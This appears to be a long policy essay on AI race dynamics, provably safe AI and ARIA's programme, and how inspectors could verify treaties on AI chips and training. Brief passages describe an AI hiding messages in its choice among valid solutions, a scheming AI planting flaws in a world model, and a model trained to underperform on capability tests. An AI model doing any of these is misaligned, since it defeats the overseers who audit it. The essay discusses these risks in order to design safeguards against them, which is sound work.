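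*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses a series of simple games to test whether AI is an arms race in which everyone must compete, as many people who doubt that states could cooperate assume. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from its rival. Building is better whatever the rival does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 that each player gets if neither builds. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10. Each player now does best by doing what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt rather than an arms race.

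With Grace's payoffs, the situation becomes an arms race again if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Above 90 per cent, nobody should build even if their rival does. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up, and uses them to show that an arms race is one of several possibilities and that people should not assume it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general threshold. If winning is worth W and disaster costs D, building alone is a mistake once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The essay is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a state that loses the race cannot retaliate. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

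The same is true of Dalrymple's model, but the fear still matters because it raises the trust a state needs. If losing to a rival's mainstream AI were worth −1 in the worked case instead of 0.1, a player would have to be 75 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate, instead of 57 per cent. Ash is wrong about which game this is, but right that a state with no second chance would hesitate to join. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the decisive military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race more likely to lead to war between great powers.

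Grace also doubts that coordination always needs a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, and no agreement is needed to prevent it because almost nobody would gain from it. A more relevant example is human genetic engineering, which most countries have barely pursued although it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. If enough governments came to see building superintelligence without a proof of safety as equally reckless, similar national laws could largely replace a treaty.

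These examples show that economic pressure does not force people to build everything they can. But they are less reassuring about a technology that a single defector could use to overpower everyone else. A country that ignored the norm against genetic engineering would wait decades for any advantage, giving its rivals time to respond.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks why an agreement is so hard to reach when so few people would have to make it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all warned about the dangers of the AI they are building. Grace thinks that if these four decided together to pause, they could probably persuade the others they needed, including China's leader, and work out how to verify the agreement.

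That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the race as inevitable. But the four men answer to investors and governments, and a company that removed its chief executive could resume building the next day. Their companies all signed the White House accord, but it did not require any of them to slow down. Needing so few signatures makes a meeting easier to arrange but does little to change what each company expects to gain by carrying on.

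### When safer technology makes rivals take more risks

Grace also argues that safety work can be worthwhile even when a rival is racing. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who devotes everything to safety has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. In Grace's model, this is still the player's best choice because it makes the rival's AI much safer.

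The conclusion depends on how the rival responds. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that making a technology safer can increase the total danger because rivals may start using versions they had been avoiding, an effect economists call risk compensation. In their model, two players learn about a technology over time and choose when to deploy it. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which they call enmity.

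In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster per attempt, and one player starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk, the players can settle into never deploying it. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they deploy it only if the player who is behind catches up. Below 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. Cutting the risk from just over 20 per cent to just under 17 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts would make a disaster less likely, because the players would already be taking as much risk as they could.

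This is also why Grace's example works. The rival is already racing as fast as it can, so extra safety cannot make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies, who take big risks anyway, than between moderate rivals who have been holding back.

Dalrymple's model leaves out risk compensation, because it keeps the chance of an accident with mainstream AI at 50 per cent whatever researchers discover. If the tools developed for provably safe AI also cut that chance to 30 per cent, racing alone in the worked case would be worth 0.70, more than the 0.66 from mutual restraint. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma and both players would race, raising the chance of an accident from 0.6 per cent under the agreement to 30 per cent.

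Stafford and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. Researchers could wait to share safety results until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or they could concentrate on making a less powerful version of the technology safe, so that states use that version instead. Provably safe AI fits the second approach well when the proofs apply only to restricted systems such as a grid controller, but less well when the same research makes it easier to train or control unconstrained AI, because each advance would then make racing more attractive.

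## Whether safety proofs can be ready in time

In Dalrymple's game model, provably safe AI can start earning money on the first day of an agreement. If the proofs are late, the players have no AI to run, and their agreement is a ban until the proofs are ready.

Suppose developers learn to build a dangerous system in 2029, but nobody can prove such a system safe until 2035. For six years, somebody would have to stop every developer able to build it, which would take much the same participants, inspectors and penalties as a ban. A slowdown that kept developers from learning to build it until 2032 would halve the gap. Provable safety avoids the need for this enforcement only if the proofs are ready before developers can build the system. New proofs may be needed in time for later systems too, because a more capable system can need a new world model and a new specification.

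The weaker version of the proposal does not require anyone to wait for a proof, so it has no such gap, but it also lets the dangerous system go ahead without one.

### A proof about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that a guarantee describes a model, and every model leaves things out. In a passage that Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered bugs in the lander's software but not the landing, or even a defective transistor that might stop the software from running. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need very detailed data on the world's initial state.

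Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann accepts that models are imperfect but replies that a model can still be safe to rely on if it allows for everything the real system can do. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation, and it usually also allows for a good deal of behavior that the real system can't produce.

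Suppose an AI controls the heater on a tank of chemicals that must stay below 50°C. Engineers don't know the exact heating rate, but they are confident that at full power the tank gains between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. The thermometer reads 40 and is accurate to within 1 degree, so the tank could already be at 41. Two minutes of full power could take it to 47, which the gatekeeper can allow. Three minutes could take it to 50, so the gatekeeper must refuse.

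This model is safe to use although it predicts the temperature badly. If the tank gains 1.5 degrees a minute, three minutes of heating would take it to 45.5 degrees at most, and the gatekeeper has blocked a harmless action. Underestimating the heating rate would be dangerous. If an impurity lets the tank gain 5 degrees a minute, the two minutes of heating that the gatekeeper allowed could take it to 51 degrees.

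Dickson's point about starting data is weaker than it looks, because the proof needs only a range, not an exact measurement. The rest of the objection holds wherever engineers can't find a bound that is both true and tight. If they knew only that the tank gains at most 10 degrees a minute, the gatekeeper would have to block even one minute of full power. For a poorly understood system, a bound loose enough to be true may rule out every useful action.

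Sometimes a crude model is good enough. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was soft rubber hitting the ball, but modelling the rubber as three springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. However, nobody had certified how large the model's error could be, and losing a point at table tennis does little harm.

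The two sides disagree most about biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann thinks a cautious approximation could avoid most of that work. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the larger defence system built around this idea is too hard for current technology. Even a perfect version would cover only one kind of harm, since a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy wheat.

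### Guarantees that last a minute

Dickson expects guarantees to hold at best "over short periods of time". Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler controller can always take over. In one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, the proof shows only that the simpler controller could still keep the system safe after the AI's next step or two. It doesn't have to show that the AI will keep the system safe indefinitely.

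On the tank, the backup switches off the heater and turns on the cooling. Suppose the temperature can rise by up to 2 more degrees before it starts to fall. The backup can then rescue the tank from anything below 48, so the gatekeeper gives the AI another minute only if the tank is certain to be below 48 at the end of it:

- The thermometer reads 40. The tank could be at 44 after another minute, so the AI keeps control.
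- The thermometer reads 43. The tank could reach 47, and the AI still keeps control.
- The thermometer reads 46. The tank could reach 50, so the backup takes over now. The tank is at 47 or less and peaks at no more than 49.

A monitor guards against mistakes in the model. If the model is right, the reading can't rise by more than 5 degrees in a minute, 3 from the heater and 2 from errors in the two readings. A jump from 40 to 46 therefore means the model is wrong, and the backup takes over. The tank is at 47 at most, so the rescue should still work, unless whatever made the model wrong, such as a blocked coolant pipe, has also disabled the backup.

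A backup controller suits a tank, which heats up gradually and can cool down again. But an AI that publishes the design of a virus does the damage in one step, and a backup controller cannot undo it.

Short guarantees must also be very strict to add up to a useful long one. Dickson accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that a proof can instead limit a probability, for example by showing that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. But if that limit covered a single day and operators renewed the certificate daily, the chance of a failure at some point in a year could be 97 per cent. Keeping the yearly risk to 1 per cent would require a daily limit of about one in 36,000.

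### Harm that nobody wrote down

Critics also doubt that anyone can write down what safety means. The controller on North and South's shared grid could satisfy its specification while cutting power to a million customers, and a more capable AI would have more ways to cause harm while satisfying its own.

Ammann replies that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can list states that the system must never enter, or require only that the backup can always recover control. AI could help find gaps in the specification by generating surprising cases that its current wording permits.

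That works for a tank, where only one number has to stay within safe limits. An AI agent on the internet could damage any computer it can reach, and a series of ordinary requests may trigger a hidden bug in one of them. Proving that the agent will harm none of these computers would require a model of them all, including their undiscovered faults. It would be much easier to prove that the agent contacts only machines on an approved list. But that restriction would make the agent less useful, and its owner's competitors might not accept the same limit.

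A clever AI could also hide messages in its choice among solutions that meet a specification. If 1,024 delivery schedules all pass the check, its choice of schedule can carry ten bits of information, and over a thousand deliveries it could send a long message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only valid one, so that the AI can either give it or decline to answer. Where that is too strict, designers can limit how many solutions the AI may choose from. Most practical problems have many good answers, so designers would probably need the looser rule more often.

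### What Ammann concedes

Ammann says the method is unsuited not only to open-ended chatbots but also to chaotic systems, in which tiny differences quickly grow large, and to problems that depend on what particular people do. A grid operator can predict a city's demand for electricity because millions of individual decisions average out, but that averaging doesn't help predict what one engineer will do after reading a persuasive message from an AI.

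The method also has an upper limit on AI capability. Ammann aims it at systems that could greatly help somebody cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that could do so might act through an effect missing from the world model, and no proof based on that model would apply. Superintelligence could well have this ability. If it does, even complete success for guaranteed safe AI would not supply the proof needed to lift a ban "until proven safe", and Tegmark and Omohundro would need something stronger for the systems that worry them most.

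### Finding proofs has become the easier part

Until recently, producing the proofs was a serious obstacle. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann recalls that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI has since become very good at this work. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only complete formal arguments. The Brief (2026) summarises a paper from May 2026 in which a later AI system proved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 other conjectures, for a few hundred dollars each.

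Later work addressed much more famous problems. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had proved a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, with a version of the proof in Lean, although it could not settle the hypothesis itself. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean.

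In the same year, OpenAI's AI proved a theorem about quantum games that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. A month earlier, GPT-5.5 had made little progress on it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is reportedly a version in the proof checker Lean, though he says it will take time to digest. Rival governments would likewise have to rely on a checker for most safety certificates, and the mathematics gives them equally good grounds for confidence.

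Results for software are less impressive but closer to what provable safety needs. Ammann's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals cites a test in which standard AI models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

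In all these cases, somebody had already stated precisely what the AI had to prove. The exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem does not require a solution to show that real water obeys the equations, whereas a safety certificate for a dam would have to account for how real water behaves. Even computer chips often lack an exact description. According to the same call, manufacturers usually specify a chip's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and ambiguities are discovered when two versions of the chip behave differently.

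Proofs also suit the way developers train AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that a proof checker gives feedback that an AI can't easily cheat, because a proof must cover every case, not just the ones in a test. Developers can therefore let an AI attempt millions of proofs and reward the valid ones. No program can check in the same way whether a world model omits an impurity in the tank, or whether a specification omits something people value.

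Dickson predicted much of this, arguing that AI would help with proofs but that the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. If overcoming them took a superintelligence, the help would come too late. Ammann originally replied that much weaker AI could assist human experts by drafting parts of a model and finding contradictions in it. That now looks plausible, given how well AI writes ordinary software. But Ammann does not want AI to do the whole job, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put a flaw into the model and then prove a valid theorem about it. People would still have to read and audit the model, which would be slow.

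In the 2026 letter, Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". One research goal in Ammann's programme thesis is for a small human team to be able to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. The thesis also leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million programme, which started in 2024, was based on a different view of what would be difficult. It set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for modelling and proof. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes another part of the plan, in which nine teams would develop numerical safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors. The teams were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than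 as a general-purpose chat service.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had noticed that each of the last four or five frontier models was more capable than expected. Because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly, Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably choose no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed. The money went to open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

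ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems, although existing projects could finish, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Ammann's programme explained that AI had advanced faster than the programme had projected. It had started from the hypothesis that the public might never get open access to high-risk AI, and now considered that hypothesis false.

This admission is significant for the comparison with bans and slowdowns because a gatekeeper restrains only the copy of an AI system that it guards. If a few companies hold all the dangerous systems, they could put each one behind a gatekeeper, and governments would know which companies to ask. Once such systems are openly available, someone can run a copy without a gatekeeper. ARIA responded by working on the systems that AI might attack. Software with no exploitable bugs protects its owner from every attacker's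 AI, whether or not anyone has agreed to restrain that AI.

The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The May call set eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week learning from the results and choosing its next target. The cycle includes attacks because a proof can't show that its specification is incomplete. Ammann is still accepting proposals, but the programme ends in late 2027.

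Many cyberattacks would still be possible even with proofs about code. The call estimates that only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that rely on code alone. The rest comes from attacks that use other methods, such as deceiving employees or compromising suppliers, and better AI will probably make deception easier too.

### When the proofs might arrive

The estimate of 3 to 15 years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the date between late 2027 and late 2039, counting from the paper's cover date of November 2024. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who made the estimate, assumed political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

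The advances of 2026 may have shortened the wait for proofs, but they helped much less with the models that the proofs depend on. The early end of the range already looks very unlikely, because it falls just before ARIA's programme ends. By then, Ammann's teams hope to have verified some important pieces of software, which is far short of a proof about a frontier AI system acting in the world.

Forecasts of AI progress vary even more. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.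 Assuming it comes this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with outstanding records. On Legg's estimate, minimal AGI would probably arrive before all but the fastest proof programmes finished. Proofs completed in 2039 would still come eight years before the earlier of the panel's two median dates.

AI can become dangerous in one field long before it masters the others, so neither milestone is quite the right one. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet was for 2027. ARIA's own statement implies that high-risk AI has already arrived in cybersecurity, before the proofs are ready.

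### Holding AI back in the meantime

Companies probably won't wait for the proofs voluntarily. Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so a company that used only verified software would lose business. He also thinks that AI which only gives advice is an unstable compromise, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Ammann responds to the criticism that verified systems are too narrow by arguing that many limited applications can together cover a large part of the economy. That gives companies a reason to adopt verified systems without giving them a reason to stop using unverified ones.

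Governments could develop the tools for a ban sooner than safety proofs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that, with the same political will, a registry of AI chips and their locations would take less than a year, while hardware-enabled guarantees (on-chip mechanisms that report or restrict what a chip computes) would take two to five years. States that wanted the strong version of provable safety would therefore probably start with a ban's registries and inspections and add proofs as they became available.

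A slowdown could narrow or widen the gap between the arrival of dangerous AI and the completion of adequate world models, depending on who does the remaining work. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at the present pace and adequate world models are eight years away, a gap of five years. Halving the pace of AI progress would put dangerous AI six years away. If people set the pace of modelling, the models would still take eight years, and the gap would shrink to two years. If AI did all the modelling and its work also slowed by half, the models would take sixteen years, and the gap would grow to ten. Ammann insists on human auditing, which puts the real case closer to the one where people set the pace.

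A ban on new training would stop AI from getting much better at modelling. But MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, which are already good at finding proofs.

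## What inspectors would have to check under each arrangement

Each state will want evidence that its rivals are keeping the agreement, whether states are still waiting for proofs or already relying on them. Inspectors might need to know where the chips are, how much computing they have done, what kind it was, what the resulting model can do, and whether a machine is running the program that its certificate describes. Checking a ban depends mostly on the location of chips and the amount of computing, which are the easiest to observe.

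### Finding the chips

A chip register gives each new AI chip a number at the factory and records its owner and location until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so new chips are fairly easy to follow. Owners would have to declare the chips they already have.

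Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such visits could begin immediately. The visits need no new technology, but a government must let foreigners into buildings that it may consider military secrets.

A less intrusive method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless somebody extracts the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network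 of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site inspections as established but invasive, and the delay method as new but not invasive. Governments could use both to enforce export controls now, which would show how well they work before a treaty depended on them.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a treaty body with legal powers would probably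 do better.

### A computing limit, worked through

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, and somebody has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of this speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days, so inspectors who came every three months could miss the whole run.

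With a tenth as many chips, the same run takes 289 days. Inspectors then have much more time to find it, but much less hardware to look for. The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for power and cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
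| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 289 days | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data-centre detection program that recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also do little to reveal small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner worked hard to hide it. These conclusions rest on public research, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

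Better algorithms would take away the extra time that inspectors gain when a cluster is small. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, then in about two years 100 chips could do as much in 29 days as 1,000 chips can today. Someone who wanted 1,000 chips now would need only 0.1% of the million that are unaccounted for.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. One reason to do so is that developers can increasingly spread a training run across many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but distributed training makes counting the chips in any single building a less reliable check.

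### What the known chips have been doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how the chips are used. The owner logs every job, and the inspectors try to confirm enough of the log that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

In the example, the run needs about 694,000 chip-hours, and 1,000 chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm how 92 per cent of those hours were used. In a country with a million chips, the share would rise to 99.992 per cent if developers could combine spare hours from different sites, and no audit is likely to be that thorough.

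Limits on the connections between chips could prevent developers from combining those hours. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a finished model's text answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, and could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology. New training methods that exchange less data might evade the limit. Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would stop frontier training while allowing other scientific computing.

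Inspectors can check the log itself by repeating part of the work:

1. During training, the owner regularly saves a copy of the model and sends the inspectors its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes.
2. The inspectors later pick some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. For each interval, the owner gives the starting copy, the data and the code to a computing centre that both sides trust.
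4. The centre repeats the calculation, and the inspectors compare the result with the hash they received at the time.

Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the owner invented 50 of them to free up chips for something else. Inspectors who repeat 60 intervals have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If the owner invented only five, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and the inspectors would have to repeat about 450 intervals to raise it to 95 per cent again. So inspectors can catch large frauds by repeating few intervals, but small ones could add up across many sites.

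It also needs a computing centre secure enough to hold both countries' secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic would reveal less. Ansari cites a 95 per cent success rate for such software where owners cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training.

Inspectors enforcing a ban that also restricts research need to know much more about what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes reviewing the code of monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods. This could expose research that inspectors never saw, because somebody who developed a method on a small hidden cluster might then want a large monitored one to use it at full scale. The paper also proposes software that would scan users' conversations with AI models for signs of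 banned research. Even if no person read the messages, that would be far more intrusive than counting chips. A slowdown that limited how much AI speeds up AI research would probably need something similar.

### People who would know

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well. Both have strong precedents, and people can report things that no instrument measures, such as whether a company quietly dropped a safety rule.

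The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year. A secret project with 200 staff would have a 98 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 staff would have only a 33 per cent chance. The small clusters that satellites can't find are therefore also the ones that insiders are least likely to report. In a country that punishes leaks severely, both chances of exposure could be much lower.

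AI may reduce the number of human insiders by taking over their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They wrote in 2024 that a few years of research could probably achieve this for systems like those of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Testing the right model

A conditional treaty that pauses development when a model becomes dangerous requires inspectors to test models. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine its models directly, but few governments would give a rival's officials that kind of access.

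Inspectors could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip where only approved code runs and even the chip's owner can't see or change what happens. The developer loads the model, the inspectors load their test, and only the score and a hash of the model come out. If the machines that serve customers later report the same hash, the inspectors know they tested the right model. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, which rules out checking a whole frontier training run. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, which would make a genuine score misleading.

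Certificates make inspection easier. On the grid that North and South share, South needs to examine only the gatekeeper instead of testing the AI. The gatekeeper is a much smaller program, and North has less reason to hide it. But South must still make sure that North is using it.

### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

South could have a flawless proof about one program while North ran a different one. The leading proposed solution is a hardware-enabled guarantee, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Ammann and Dalrymple are among the guarantee's four designers.

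A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read everything that passes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If anyone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. On North's grid, the check would work like this:

1. The certificate includes a hash of the gatekeeper program that it covers.
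2. When North's machine starts, the guarantee processor computes the hash of the program that North has loaded.
3. South sends a new random number. The processor signs this number and the hash together, using a key that never leaves the enclosure.
4. South checks the signature against the public key listed for that machine in the chip register, then compares the hash with the one in the certificate.

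The random number prevents North from replaying an old answer. The same hardware could help enforce a ban, since the processors can add up their records and sign a claim that a training run stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact amount.

The signature establishes that a genuine machine is running the gatekeeper, but not that this machine controls the batteries. North could leave it answering South's messages while a different computer controlled them. South might insist on batteries that obey only commands signed by the gatekeeper, but then it would need to check the batteries, and someone would eventually have to inspect the wiring in person. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem with military AI, where it would be very hard to ensure that nobody replaced the guaranteed chip during a war.

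South must also trust the factory, because a sealed box could contain something other than the published design. Petrie and colleagues want the designs open to everyone and the supply chain monitored by all the parties. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices.

No enclosure is likely to keep out a determined state forever. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, which nobody can break into without leaving traces, and compares this to nuclear inspections. That could be enough for a computing limit if inspectors checked often enough to find the damage before a long training run finished. It is much less satisfactory for Tegmark and Omohundro's chip rule, which is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, because evidence of tampering is not much use once an unproved superintelligence is running.

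Estimates of when such hardware could be ready vary. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop meters built into new chips, plus 4 years for those chips to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Adding devices to existing chips could avoid much of that wait, so a treaty needed soon depends heavily on whether that approach works.

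Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Governments can already inspect sites, monitor power and control exports, but on-chip meters, cryptographic proofs of training and built-in off-switches still need research. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that most of the methods they survey need years of work. They still think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

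### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Many of the less intrusive methods depend on digital signatures, and AI has recently found flaws in some widely used cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not publish the details, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

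Outsiders have tried to work out which cryptography is weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US National Security Agency (NSA) advice that the weakness is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the internet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays a similar claim that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance does not call any of these algorithms broken or weakened.

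If Valsorda is right, remote inspection methods are the most at risk. An elliptic-curve signature is secure only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Anyone who could do this could sign false reports without opening the enclosure, so the device would never erase its keys. The reports could misstate a chip's location, its computing total or whether it is running the gatekeeper. The safety proof would still be valid, because checking it relies only on logic, but South would no longer know which machine it applied to.

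Signature checks built permanently into a chip would be especially hard to repair. Ansari describes an off-switch design that repeats an elliptic-curve signature check in thousands of places across the chip and stores the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the design used a weak curve, attackers could forge licences to keep the chip running, and no software update would stop them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA has told operators of national security systems to identify equipment they can't patch. States that had built a treaty around millions of such chips might have to replace them all.

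Zero-knowledge proofs could also be affected, because some of the most compact ones use pairing-based cryptography, which Valsorda notes is on the NSA's list of methods to look for. Repeating part of a training run is safer because it relies on hashes, while the NSA's list concerns key exchange and signatures. Site visits, cameras that inspectors check in person, limits on cables and interviews with staff need no cryptography.

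Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor is easier to repair than a fixed circuit because its software can be updated. They suggest that it could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. But the processor verifies each update by its signature, so owners would have to install a new signature algorithm before anyone could forge signatures under the old one.

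Switching to post-quantum signatures would not be a permanent fix. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affected no system in use. In late November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical result that, as Otto reports, left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new standards over the long run. A treaty that relied on signatures would therefore need replaceable algorithms and a right to inspect sites in person if the signatures failed.

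### Smuggled chips, rented chips and downloaded models

Export controls are the closest so far to a real test of chip control. Ansari cites an assessment that American controls have been "mostly successful" at limiting the spread of the best chips, although traders have evaded them by re-exporting through other countries. PBS News reported in December 2026 that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

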